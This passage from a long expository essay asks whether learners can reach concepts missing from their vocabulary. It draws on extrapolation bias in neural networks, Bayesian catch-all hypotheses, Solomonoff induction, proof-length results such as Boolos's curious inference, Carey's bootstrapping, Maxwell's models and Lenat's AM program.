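The target and the alternative agree on both training rows and disagree on both of the others. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every new example repeats one of the first two rows. More generally, if f is the target, then

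f(x) + (1 − x₁)·Δ(x)

fits the training data perfectly for any function Δ, since 1 − x₁ is zero throughout. Choosing Δ = x₂ turns x₁x₂ into x₂. With 15 inputs instead of two, there are 16,384 unseen cases, and the training data are compatible with either answer in each of them.

So the learner's own biases determine what it does on the unseen cases. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network tend to learn low-degree functions, which multiply fewer variables together. Since x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂ has degree 2, the learner learns x₂. In an example from the paper, the lowest-degree replacement for x₁x₂ + x₁x₃x₄ is x₂ + x₃x₄.

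They proved this for three simple types of network. One is the random features model, which has a single hidden layer of units with fixed random weights, so training only adjusts how much each unit counts. A random unit responds only weakly to a product of k variables. With d inputs, the squares of the trained weights must therefore sum to at least roughly dᵏ for the network to output such a product. With 15 inputs, that is about 15 for x₂ and 225 for x₁x₂, ignoring constants. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it arrives at x₂. The theorem is exact only in the limit of many units and many inputs, and it requires a target that depends on just a few of the inputs.

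Transformers behaved similarly in experiments. In one, the target was the product of two of the 15 inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the training data left out every case where both were −1. The transformer learned something very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which equals the product for the three combinations in training but gives −3 instead of 1 when both inputs are −1.

Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen for non-Boolean Functions*, found that the preference for low degree can fail when the inputs are ordinary whole numbers. In those cases, some random features models and transformers settled on functions of higher degree. One of their examples is multiplication with one factor always equal to 1. Adding the numbers and subtracting 1 fits such data perfectly, but it gives 6 for 3 × 4.

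A frozen variable does more harm the more the target depends on it. Suppose the target includes a term c·x₁ and the learner treats that term as the constant c. When x₁ becomes −1, the learner's answer is off by 2c, which hardly matters if c is tiny. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier paper on frozen variables, also related the error to the variable's influence on the target.

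Extrapolation can fail even when the new inputs are no larger than the old ones. In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025), a transformer learned to predict linear functions from inputs between 0 and 1, but its accuracy dropped sharply on inputs between −1 and 0.

Designers can prevent this failure if they know what the training data don't reveal. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the product of two bits. Standard transformers got every seen case right and every unseen case wrong. When the researchers added an adjustable mask that steered attention towards the interaction between the two relevant bits, accuracy on the unseen cases rose to 100%. Choosing starting weights that produced a similar attention pattern didn't help, apparently because training erased the pattern. To design the mask,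 the researchers had to know which bits interact, and they could not have learned this from the training data.

The heat case has the same structure. The heat a body gives up is its weight times its fall in temperature times its heat capacity. If we measure capacities relative to water, the capacity is 1 in every experiment that uses only water, so we can't tell from those experiments that heat capacity belongs in the formula.

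But a frozen variable is not quite the same as a missing concept. Since x₁ is one of the recorded inputs, a cautious learner could detect that it never varied and decline to answer when it does. The learner can also easily express the product x₁x₂ in its vocabulary, so it lacks only the evidence. Boerhaave had almost the opposite problem, because he had the result for mercury but neither of the hypotheses he considered could explain it.

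### Theories that nobody has formulated

Philosophers call a general version of Boerhaave's problem the problem of new theories. It arises in Bayesian reasoning, where a person assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them on evidence E using Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

In the standard Bayesian approach, the probabilities of the known hypotheses add up to 1. This leaves zero for any hypothesis that nobody has formulated, and no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The list of hypotheses therefore limits a Bayesian the way a hypothesis class limits a learner.

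Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she started with equal probabilities for the two, she should now be 99.99997% sure that the kitchen is careless. Yet even a careless kitchen would produce this result only about once in 3,000 inspections.

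She then considers a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she had given all three equal initial probabilities, the same evidence would now put the contaminated strips at 99.97% and the careless kitchen at 0.03%. Her first calculation correctly compared the two kinds of kitchen, but it greatly overstated how confident she should be in either.

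Statisticians have argued for decades about how to treat hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. In an exchange reproduced in *G.A. Barnard* (2015), George Barnard objected that hypotheses have to be definite enough to give probabilities for the data. Dennis Lindley replied that a posterior probability compares only the hypotheses suggested so far, and that statisticians would of course include a brilliant new one if somebody came up with it tomorrow. Maurice Bartlett objected that this would make Lindley inconsistent, presumably because the earlier probabilities had assigned no probability to the new hypothesis.

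One way to leave room for new theories is to include a catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the known hypotheses is true. Abner Shimony made it part of his account of scientific inference in 1970 and suggested giving it no definite probability. John Earman (1992) described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking some of its probability. But he worried that later theories would start with less and less probability. For example, if the catch-all starts at 20% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the fifth theory starts at about 0.6%. He also doubted that shaving off adequately describes scientific revolutions.

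Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking shares by leaving the catch-all's probability as an unknown, τ. The initial probability of each known hypothesis is then

P(H) = (1 − τ) · P(H | one of the known hypotheses is true)

Nobody can calculate this without knowing τ, and the catch-all is too vague to give the evidence a definite probability. But both unknowns cancel when we divide the probability of one known hypothesis by that of another. The inspector can say that a careless kitchen is about three million times as likely as a careful one, although she can't say how likely either is overall. When it occurs to her that the strips might be contaminated, she takes the initial probability of that hypothesis from the catch-all, works out how probable contamination would have made the old evidence, and keeps the ratio between the other two hypotheses unchanged.

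This is a good way to add a new theory once somebody has thought of it, but it doesn't generate the theory. Wenmackers and Romeijn treat the decision to introduce one as external to their model, though they note that it is typically prompted by evidence that would be very surprising under every known hypothesis, such as five positive tests.

The change also has a drawback. A standard Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis some positive probability has a kind of extrapolation guarantee, because with probability 1 her predictions converge on the true probabilities. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) showed that she can lose this guarantee if new hypotheses keep arriving forever. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and she has already formulated the correct hypothesis. Every so often, someone proposes that the next toss is certain to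 be tails, and she gives this new hypothesis a probability of 20%. Even if she gives the correct hypothesis the other 80%, she will put the chance of tails at 28% instead of 10%, and she will repeat this error with each such proposal.

New hypotheses are especially dangerous when they fit old data too well. After ten tosses, someone can propose a hypothesis that made those ten results certain. Even with an initial probability of 1 in 200, that hypothesis will typically have a posterior probability above 10%. Sterkenburg and de Heide restore a version of the guarantee by limiting how much initial probability new hypotheses can receive and not counting past data in their favor. If only finitely many new hypotheses are added, the original guarantee holds without these changes. In both cases, the guarantee applies only after someone has formulated the true hypothesis.

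### Almost no error to learn from

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives another reason why machines might not make conceptual leaps. He is responding to the idea that scientific discovery is a form of data compression, in which a system looks for a short program that predicts its observations. Such a system learns from its errors. If it reduces its squared prediction error by gradient descent, the change to each parameter is proportional to the error, so the parameters hardly change when its predictions are nearly perfect.

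When Einstein began working on gravity, Newton's theory fit the observations almost perfectly. Experiments had shown that inertial and gravitational mass were equal to within about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, was about one part in 12 million of the angle the planet travelled. Zahavy argues that an error this small would not have driven a learning system to rebuild its account of space and time.

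One could argue that Einstein was compressing theories instead of data, since he brought inertia and gravity under one principle. Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Einstein went through complicated and incorrect equations while developing it, and a system looking for short descriptions might have preferred to add the planet Vulcan to Newton's theory. This reply is plausible, although Zahavy doesn't calculate the length of either description.

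But Zahavy also concedes that prediction error isn't the only possible signal. He thinks an AI searching the scientific literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have noticed that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations for electromagnetism conflicted with Newton's absolute time. Both theories were in print, so this would have required no new measurements.

This concession weakens the argument a lot. A system can treat a contradiction as an error and try to remove it. It can also test a proposed solution by working out its consequences, which Zahavy believes current models can do. He thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions from 1915 could derive general relativity, and that current systems could in principle find mistakes like the one that had delayed the theory. So the tiny prediction error is an obstacle only for a system that learns from nothing else. Einstein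 had the same tiny error and still found the theory. Language models learn to predict text, which can include physicists' arguments about problems in their own theories, rather than training directly on planetary positions.

Zahavy fairly replies that finding a contradiction is different from finding the solution. For example, there was more than one way to reconcile gravity with special relativity. Gunnar Nordström's 1912 theory did so but gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. Einstein had the equivalence principle to guide him, and Zahavy thinks he found it by imagining what a falling person would feel. Zahavy suggests that a machine would need a simulated world to act in, and he limits this proposal to the physical sciences.

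According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that a language model can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease, but denies that it can invent a cause for which language has no template. In the terms of the theorems, he claims that the equivalence principle lies outside the model's hypothesis class. The small prediction error is weak evidence for this, because a hypothesis can be in the class even if nothing in the data favours it. Jeannot similarly objects that language models only recombine their training data, but regards the question as open.

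### Limits of the conclusion

Not every guarantee excludes missing concepts. Gold's guarantee can cover rules whose concepts nobody has formed, and other guarantees cover every computable function, although no computer could run the learners they describe. If the right rule is among those covered and the labels are correct, the learner will eventually find it. The claim that guarantees exclude missing concepts is more defensible for guarantees that also specify how much data is enough. Without knowing how much is enough, anyone relying on the learner's answer to an unsolved question couldn't tell whether it had reached the right rule yet.

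A learner may also succeed without a guarantee. Black and Einstein had no theorem assuring them of success. Ma and colleagues tested standard transformers on a task that asks for the majority vote of three bits. The transformers had no guarantee on this task, but they averaged 60% accuracy on unseen cases. This is only weak evidence, because accuracy varied a lot between runs and a wrong rule can do almost as well. For example, in the version of the task that Abbe and colleagues describe, the first two bits are never both −1 during training, and the lowest-degree function has the correct sign in half of the unseen cases.

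Some theorems do predict errors outside the training data, but only under further assumptions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that if a language model gives any probability to statements that aren't in its training data, it will very probably give some to false ones. They assume that true statements are rare and that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The second assumption is wrong for arithmetic, since anyone who has learned to add from examples can tell a correct new sum from an incorrect one. It would also fail for a new scientific theory if the existing evidence favoured that theory over its rivals.

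## Can a new concept always be rewritten in the old vocabulary?

Many concepts that were once new can be defined in older terms. Black's heat capacity can be defined by comparing temperature changes, and Einstein defined simultaneity using clocks and light signals. If every new concept can be defined this way, any answer that uses one can be rewritten as a longer answer that doesn't. A question that seems to need a missing concept would then need only a long answer, and length is one of the axes that extrapolation guarantees cover. This is probably the best reply to the claim that conceptual novelty is a separate kind of difficulty.

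### Eliminating a definition

An explicit definition gives a new term the same meaning as an expression people already understand. For positive whole numbers:

p is prime if and only if p is greater than 1 and, whenever p = a × b, either a = 1 or b = 1

Logicians usually require a definition to have two properties:

- **Eliminability.** Every sentence that uses the new term must be equivalent to one that doesn't. "There is a prime greater than 100" becomes "there is a number greater than 100 that is not the product of two numbers greater than 1".
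- **Conservativeness.** The definition must not allow anyone to prove a sentence in the old vocabulary that they couldn't prove before. Suppose somebody defines 1/x, for every number x, as the number that gives 1 when multiplied by x. Then 0 × (1/0) = 1, but zero times anything is 0, so 0 = 1. The sentence "0 = 1" doesn't contain the new term, and arithmetic didn't prove it before.

A conservative extension is a theory that adds new terms, and perhaps new axioms, but proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. Proper definitions always produce conservative extensions, but some conservative extensions contain terms that have no explicit definition in the old vocabulary.

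An eliminable concept therefore never changes which questions in the old vocabulary have provable answers. It only changes the length of sentences and proofs, though it can change them a lot. We can say "there are at least three books" without numbers by saying that there are books x, y and z and that no two are the same. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, estimated that a similar sentence for a million books would take about ten million symbols and stretch for 10 km in print.

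### A learner that weighs every program

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that takes this reply as far as it can go. The learner guesses each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones before seeing it, and the sequence could encode questions and their answers. Its hypotheses are all the programs that some universal computer can run. A program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^−ℓ, and the programs are formatted so that the weights sum to at most 1. The learner drops every program that contradicts the sequence so far, then guesses the symbol to which the remaining programs give more total weight.

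Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence. The program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and keeps it, because its predictions are never wrong. Each wrong guess by the learner removes at least half of the remaining total weight. After 101 wrong guesses, the total would be at most 2⁻¹⁰¹, which is less than the weight of that program alone. So the learner makes at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gets a slightly looser limit, about 1.4 times the length of the program, from a more general theorem.

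There is a similar bound for sequences with some randomness. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result from 1978:

Σ E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] < ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant

Here μ_t is the true probability that symbol t is a 1, given the earlier symbols, and ξ_t is the learner's probability. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. The left side is the sum of the expected squared errors over the infinite sequence. If K(μ) is 100, the total is at most about 35 plus the constant.

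Solomonoff's guarantee covers every computable target, including those whose concepts nobody has formed. Gold's guarantee covers many such targets too, but Solomonoff's also bounds the expected number of errors. If a missing concept takes 1,000 bits to define, it adds at most about 1,000 wrong guesses.

No computer can run this learner. If one could, a short program could run the learner, compute each guess in advance and always print the opposite symbol. The learner would be wrong every time on a sequence that has a short program, which contradicts the bound. The same construction works against any learner that a computer can run, so every practical approximation is wrong every time on some computable sequence.

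The bound also depends on the language we write the programs in. We can run a program from one language in another by adding a translator, so changing the language changes K(μ) by at most the length of the translator. That length doesn't depend on μ, but it can be huge. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a bad enough choice of language, or formally of universal machine, makes the error bound arbitrarily large.

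Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that in most programming languages, the shortest program that prints zeros forever is shorter than the shortest one that prints ten zeros followed by ones. But in some equally powerful languages the second program is shorter, and a learner using one of them may expect a one after seeing ten zeros. Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that learners with different languages come to agree as they see more data, and that computers can run approximations. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations don't always come to agree.

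Language dependence is a serious problem for the reply. Heat capacity might take five bits to express in a language that includes it as a primitive, and a thousand in another. The bound is therefore small only if the learner's starting vocabulary suits the target, and the original worry was that it might not.

The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors happen. If the sequence starts with 10,000 easy questions whose answers don't depend on the missing concept, followed by hard questions whose answers do, the learner could get every easy question right and make all of its errors on the hard ones. It would recover only because it sees the correct answer after each guess, and nobody can provide those answers for unsolved questions.

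Approximation makes things worse for unusual targets. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, considered a predictor that is nearly as good as Solomonoff's on average. If we draw targets at random according to their weights, its expected total loss is within η bits of the best possible. They proved that its total squared error on a particular target μ is at most proportional to

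K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ)

If K(μ) is 30 and η is a thousandth of a bit, the first term is 30 and the second is about a million. For infinitely many targets, some predictor that meets the condition is this bad, up to a constant factor. Li and Teng construct one by making the predictor guess at random for a long time after an opening that is very rare among the training sequences. This barely affects the average loss, but a target that always begins with that opening gets all of the random guesses.

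If we average over targets by weight, the extra error is only proportional to η. So a predictor can do very well on typical tasks but badly on a target that takes a long program to describe, as a target with a missing concept might. Li and Teng see their results as a reason to add training data for rare but important kinds of task. That is sensible, but people can only add data for kinds of task they already know about.

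### The cost of doing without a concept

If a new concept only abbreviates something, removing it usually lengthens proofs by a manageable amount. Avigad (2001), in *Eliminating Definitions and Skolem Functions in First-Order Logic*, showed this for first-order theories, where a statement can be about all numbers but not about all sets of numbers. If the theory proves that there are at least two objects, removing its definitions lengthens a proof at most polynomially. For example, a proof of 1,000 symbols might grow to a million.

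It can be far more expensive to remove lemmas, the intermediate results that a proof establishes once and then reuses. George Boolos (1984) described a formula in *Don't eliminate cut* that has a proof of fewer than 3,280 characters in a system that allows lemmas. In two popular systems that don't, every proof has more than 2¹²⁸ characters, or about 3 × 10³⁸. ("Cut" is the logicians' name for the rule that allows lemmas.)

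Lemmas can make a proof much shorter. Suppose that a property passes from each number to the next, and we want to show that it passes from 0 to 2¹²⁸. Applying the rule twice proves a first lemma, that the property passes from any x to x + 2. Applying that lemma twice proves a second, that it passes from any x to x + 4. After 128 lemmas we have the result. Without lemmas, we would have to apply the original rule 2¹²⁸ times.

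Lemmas matter for conceptual novelty because they can involve ideas that don't appear in the theorem or the axioms. A proof without lemmas, called a cut-free proof, can only use formulas built from pieces of the axioms and the theorem. According to Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, no stack of exponentials of fixed height limits how much longer a proof can get when we remove its lemmas. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, found that the height of the stack can be almost the depth of the most complex formula in the original proof.

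Kurt Gödel had found a similar gap between whole theories in 1936. Let Z₁ be a theory of numbers, Z₂ a theory that adds sets of numbers, Z₃ one that adds sets of those sets, and so on. Choose any computable function g, however fast it grows. There are infinitely many sentences that both Z_n and Z_{n+1} prove and for which

k > g(l)

where k is the length of the shortest proof in Z_n and l is the length of the shortest proof in Z_{n+1}. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a general argument that explains why such gaps exist:

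1. Choose a sentence σ that Z_{n+1} proves and Z_n doesn't. For any sentence φ, Z_{n+1} has a short proof of "σ or φ", which proves σ and then adds "or φ".
2. Suppose that some computable g limited how much longer the shortest proof in Z_n could be. A computer could then find out whether Z_n proves "σ or φ" by checking every possible proof up to the limit.
3. But no algorithm can do this for every φ. It would amount to deciding what follows from Z_n together with the denial of σ, and that is impossible for any consistent theory that contains this much arithmetic. So no such g exists.

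The stronger theory can shorten proofs without proving anything new in the old vocabulary. Ketland gives the example of Peano arithmetic, a standard first-order theory of numbers, and a conservative extension that adds sets. The two theories prove exactly the same sentences about numbers, but some of the proofs are vastly longer without the sets.

Boolos's most famous example, from *A Curious Inference* (1987), uses a function that grows extremely fast:

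- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

The first row of values, f(1, x), is 2x. The second, f(2, x), is 2^x. The third, f(3, x), is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below, so f(3, 4) = 65,536. The value of f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos. Suppose a property D holds for 1 and, whenever it holds for a number, it also holds for the next. Boolos's inference is that D then holds for f(5, 5).

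Most people can see that this is right, but Boolos proved that any derivation of it in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, even if the system allows lemmas. An exponential stack of only five twos has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

In second-order logic, which can also talk about all sets, the proof takes about a page. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos’s Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, sets it out in a form that a computer can check:

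1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains x + 1. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set.
2. The things that have property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D.
3. If x and y are in N, then f(x, y) is in N too. The proof uses induction on x and, within it, induction on y.
4. Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is in N, so it has property D.

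N doesn't appear in the premises or the conclusion, so we can state the question in the old vocabulary. First-order logic can't define N, because the definition refers to every inductive set. We could in principle prove the answer in the old vocabulary too, but nobody will ever write that proof down.

Even a completely eliminable concept can affect whether anyone finds a proof. In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) gave Boolos's problem to automated theorem provers for higher-order logic, which can define N. The provers failed without help. When the researchers added two definitions, one for "inductive" and one for "f(x, y) is in the smallest inductive set", several provers found a short proof and derived the necessary lemmas themselves. In *Automation of Boolos’ Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (2025), the same team showed that a single definition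 was enough. The definitions were only shorthand for expressions that the provers could already write, so they helped by singling those expressions out.

A guarantee about length has little value in a case like this. Suppose a theorem guaranteed that a learner would write correct first-order proofs of any length. It would cover Boolos's inference, but the learner could never finish the proof. The learner could instead search for a helpful definition, which is much shorter. But a language with 30 symbols has about 3.5 × 10²⁹ strings of 20 symbols, and trying a billion per second would take about ten trillion years. A learner needs some way to tell which definitions are promising, and the theorems about length don't provide one.

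Asvin G. (2026), in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, makes a similar point with the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements gives very little information, because each failure rules out only one of them. The covering is impossible because every domino covers one light square and one dark square, but the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Colour is easy to eliminate here, since it depends only on whether a square's row and column numbers add up to an even number. Asvin G. argues that a concept like this is valuable because it gives the solver a new move, counting colours, and that description length doesn't measure this.

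It isn't clear how often ordinary concepts shorten proofs as much as Boolos's. Pudlak wrote in 1998 that logicians could only prove lower bounds on proof length for artificial statements or for very weak systems. Harvey Friedman, in an exchange that includes Heck's *Explosion and Cut Required* (2022), described a proof that takes about ten pages with lemmas and wouldn't fit in the solar system without them, but he said that finding familiar, mathematically exciting examples was still an open problem. Ketland's more everyday example is that if 100 people each live in one of 99 houses, at least two of them share a house. He thought that a proof without numbers or sets would probably need more than 100 million symbols, which is far too long for a person but not for a computer.

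### Theoretical terms in science

Philosophers of science have debated whether physics could do without terms such as "electron" that refer to things nobody can directly observe. Carl Hempel posed the problem in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). If theoretical terms don't help to connect observations, scientists don't need them. If they do help, scientists could state the connections directly, so they still don't need the terms.

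A theorem William Craig proved in 1953 seems to support this conclusion. If a computer can list all the theorems of a theory, and the theory's vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical terms, then there is another theory that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational theorems. Constructing this theory doesn't require defining the theoretical terms.

The construction starts with a computer listing the theorems of the original theory. For each theorem that uses only observational terms, the new theory gets an axiom that repeats the theorem as many times as its position on the list, joined by "and". If the seventh theorem qualifies, for example, its axiom contains seven copies. The repetition lets us check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the copies, running the list to that position and seeing whether the repeated sentence is there.

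Craig's theorem shows that theoretical terms can be eliminated in a very weak sense. The observational theory that replaces the original usually has infinitely many axioms, with no organisation beyond their order in a list, and the construction derives them from the original theory. Someone who lacked the concept of an electron therefore couldn't use this method to reach the observational theory before having the original one.

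Hempel's own answer to the dilemma was that theories also support conclusions that don't follow logically. In a simplified version of his example, a theory implies that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30°C. It doesn't imply that everything with the first two properties is phosphorus, so no connection between the observations follows logically, and Craig's replacement would contain none. But a chemist who noticed the smell and the solubility would conclude that the substance was probably phosphorus and keep it cool. Someone could add the missing connection as a separate observational rule, but they would need some reason to expect it to hold.

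### Learning a concept that one could not express

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that nobody can learn a concept they couldn't already express. He thought learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing it. Suppose somebody is learning the made-up word "flurg", which applies to things that are red or square. They do so by confirming the hypothesis that flurg things are red or square. But to form that hypothesis they must already be able to think "red or square", so they have learned only what the word means.

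Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be innate or come from some process other than learning, such as maturation. He also thought that most everyday concepts have no definitions in simpler terms, so he had to accept that a great many are innate. Critics found this absurd for a concept like "carburettor". Still, his argument fits Solomonoff's learner, whose hypotheses include every program from the start. The data only change how much weight each one has.

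Susan Carey replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009). Her main example is how children learn whole numbers. According to Carey, infants can keep track of up to three or four individual objects, and they can judge roughly which of two larger collections has more. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

Children first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a list of sounds. Many two-year-olds can recite the list but grab a handful when asked for three toys. Over a year or so, they learn the exact meanings of "one", "two" and "three", one at a time. Then they notice that moving to the next word corresponds to adding one more object, and they extend this to the rest of the list. Carey calls this process bootstrapping. The memorised words act as placeholders, with a fixed order but almost no meaning, and the child gives them meaning later. If she is right, children acquire a concept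 they couldn't express before, and they do so without testing a hypothesis that already contains it.

Critics say the last step assumes what it is supposed to explain. Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield pointed out in 2006 that the child's evidence also fits a number system that repeats, like the hours on a clock. To rule this out, the child seems to need the idea that each number has a new successor, which is a large part of the concept of whole number. Fodor and Georges Rey similarly objected that a child who can notice the analogy between "next word" and "one more" must already be able to represent both sides of it. Carey could answer that a child may have a bias towards the right generalization without having a concept of it, just as a neural network can be biased towards simple functions without representing simplicity.

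Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman built a computer model of this process in 2012. Its primitives include operations on small sets, a way to move to the next word in a list and a way for a program to call itself. Like children, the model learns "one", "two" and "three" in order as it sees more examples of number words, then switches to a program that counts. That program was among its possible hypotheses from the start, so Fodor could say that the model learned nothing it couldn't already express. But in that sense, a new computer can already express every program anyone will write for it. Fodor's conclusion may be true of such a learner, but we can't use it to predict which concepts the learner will reach or how long it will take.

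## Can new concepts be reached by small steps?

Another reply to the argument is that people and machines always reach new concepts through a series of small steps, each close to what they already had. On this view, the change looks like a leap only if we compare just the start and the end. Carey's account of how children learn to count has this form. If the reply is right, a learner that can manage each step could reach the concept, and a guarantee for one step might extend to the whole series.

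### Maxwell's models

James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism is a good historical test because he published the intermediate stages. Nersessian (2002), in *The cognitive basis of model-based reasoning in science*, argues that scientists often form new concepts by building a series of models. They combine features of a familiar system with features of whatever they want to explain, then use any mismatch to choose the next model. Nersessian (2023), in *Reasoning From Imagery and Analogy in Scientific Concept Formation*, says that philosophers as different as Hans Reichenbach and Paul Feyerabend held the opposite view, that scientists don't reach new concepts by reasoning.

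Maxwell wanted a theory in which electric and magnetic forces take time to pass through the space between bodies. Michael Faraday had already pictured magnetism as lines of force that pull along their length and push one another apart sideways. In papers from 1861 and 1862, Maxwell proceeded roughly as follows:

1. A spinning column of fluid bulges outwards and shortens, which resembles the behaviour of Faraday's lines. Maxwell therefore imagined space as full of tiny vortices that spin around the lines.
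2. Neighbouring vortices that spin the same way would rub against each other. Engineers solve this problem in machines by putting an idle wheel between two gears. Maxwell put small rolling particles between the vortices and treated their flow as electric current. If a vortex speeds up, it pushes the particles, which matches Faraday's discovery that a changing magnetic field can produce a current.
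3. He then made the vortices elastic, so that the particles could shift slightly even in an insulator. Elastic materials carry waves, and he calculated from electrical measurements that waves in this one would travel at about 310,700 km per second. The figure he had for light was about 314,900, and he concluded that light is a wave in the same medium.

According to Physics World, Maxwell called the model "imaginary". In 1865 he restated the theory without the vortices and wheels. Davies (1999), summarising another of Nersessian's papers, explains that the final laws describe a kind of system that doesn't correspond to any of the mechanical systems Maxwell had used.

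One of Maxwell's mistakes suggests that his models helped him reach his equations, though some historians regard them as illustrations that contributed little. He first gave the current produced by the shifting particles the wrong direction, and CogSci Summaries reports Nersessian's view that his reasoning from the model explains this. He would have had little reason to make that mistake if he had already had the equations and added the model afterwards.

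This is strong evidence that reasoning can produce a new concept, but weaker evidence that the steps were small, since nobody has a way to measure them. Nersessian points out that mechanics contained no ready-made analogy, so Maxwell had to construct one from two branches of the subject. Dropping the mechanism but keeping its equations was also a different kind of move from adding a wheel. Maxwell didn't complete the change, because he still believed some medium filled space. Physicists gave up the medium only after 1905.

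### Simultaneous discoveries

If a new concept is only a small step away, several people should take that step at about the same time, and they often do. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) writes that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which people independently made the same discovery, and he cites a 1922 list of about 150. In an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, so only discoveries made by one person need a special explanation.

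Some of these cases involved major conceptual changes. Mathematicians had assumed for two thousand years that Euclid's geometry was the only one possible, but around 1830 János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently published non-Euclidean geometries. This shows that people could reach the concept from the mathematics the two men shared, but not that the concept was close to that mathematics.

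Merton gives the main reason, which is that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians work on a problem independently, and each has a 0.2% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is 59%, so historians would probably record a simultaneous discovery, even though each mathematician was almost certain to fail. With only 100 mathematicians, the chance that anyone succeeds falls to 18%. Merton concluded that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well, and that funders who cut "wasteful duplication" might prevent some discoveries altogether.

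The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Scientists who read the same textbooks tend to miss the same things, and a thousand copies of one AI model may do so even more.

The timing of independent discoveries can suggest how hard an idea was to reach. Einstein formulated the equivalence principle in 1907, and nobody is known to have found it independently in the next eight years. In November 1915, David Hilbert arrived at nearly the same equations for gravity as Einstein, after hearing him lecture on the unfinished theory that summer. Perhaps the principle was harder to find than the equations were for someone who already knew the principle, although few other physicists were working on gravity at the time.

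### Programs that invent concepts

Machines should make a cleaner test, because we can list what they started with. Lenat's AM began with about 100 elementary concepts about sets and 250 rules of thumb for exploring them. Lenat, in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, reports that it rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, including the natural numbers. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, describes the main steps:

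1. AM had a test for whether two lists are equal. It loosened this to a test for whether they are the same size.
2. It looked for a standard form that all lists of one size could share, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T. "T, T, T" then stood for any list of three things.
3. It restricted its operations on lists to these lists of Ts, which gave it addition and multiplication.
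4. It noticed that some numbers have exactly two divisors and gave them a category of their own, the primes.
5. It restricted addition to primes, saw that the results seemed to cover the even numbers, and proposed Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

This comes close to the thought experiment in which a model forms the concept of number from apples and chairs. However, AM had only lists of Ts, and it was Lenat who named them "Numbers".

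AM eventually stopped finding anything interesting. Lenat first blamed its lack of new rules of thumb for the new areas it had opened up. When he tried to produce such rules by the same method, he realised why the method had worked so well in mathematics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, emphasise how AM represented its concepts. Each one was a short program in the language Lisp, which is closely related to mathematics. A Lisp program for comparing lists amounts to this:

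Two lists are equal if both are empty, or if *their first items match and* the rest of the lists are equal.

Deleting the words in italics is a small change, but it turns the test for equality into a test for whether two lists have the same length, which is a forerunner of the concept of number. But a program could also compare two lists by converting each into a single code and checking whether the codes match, and no small deletion from that program would produce a test for equal length. The size of a step therefore depends on the language in which the learner writes its concepts, and a person chose AM's language.

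The rules of thumb had no such relationship to Lisp. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that small changes to the rules' code almost always produced useless rules, or worse. He therefore designed a new language in which small changes usually made sense, and used it for AM's successor, Eurisko.

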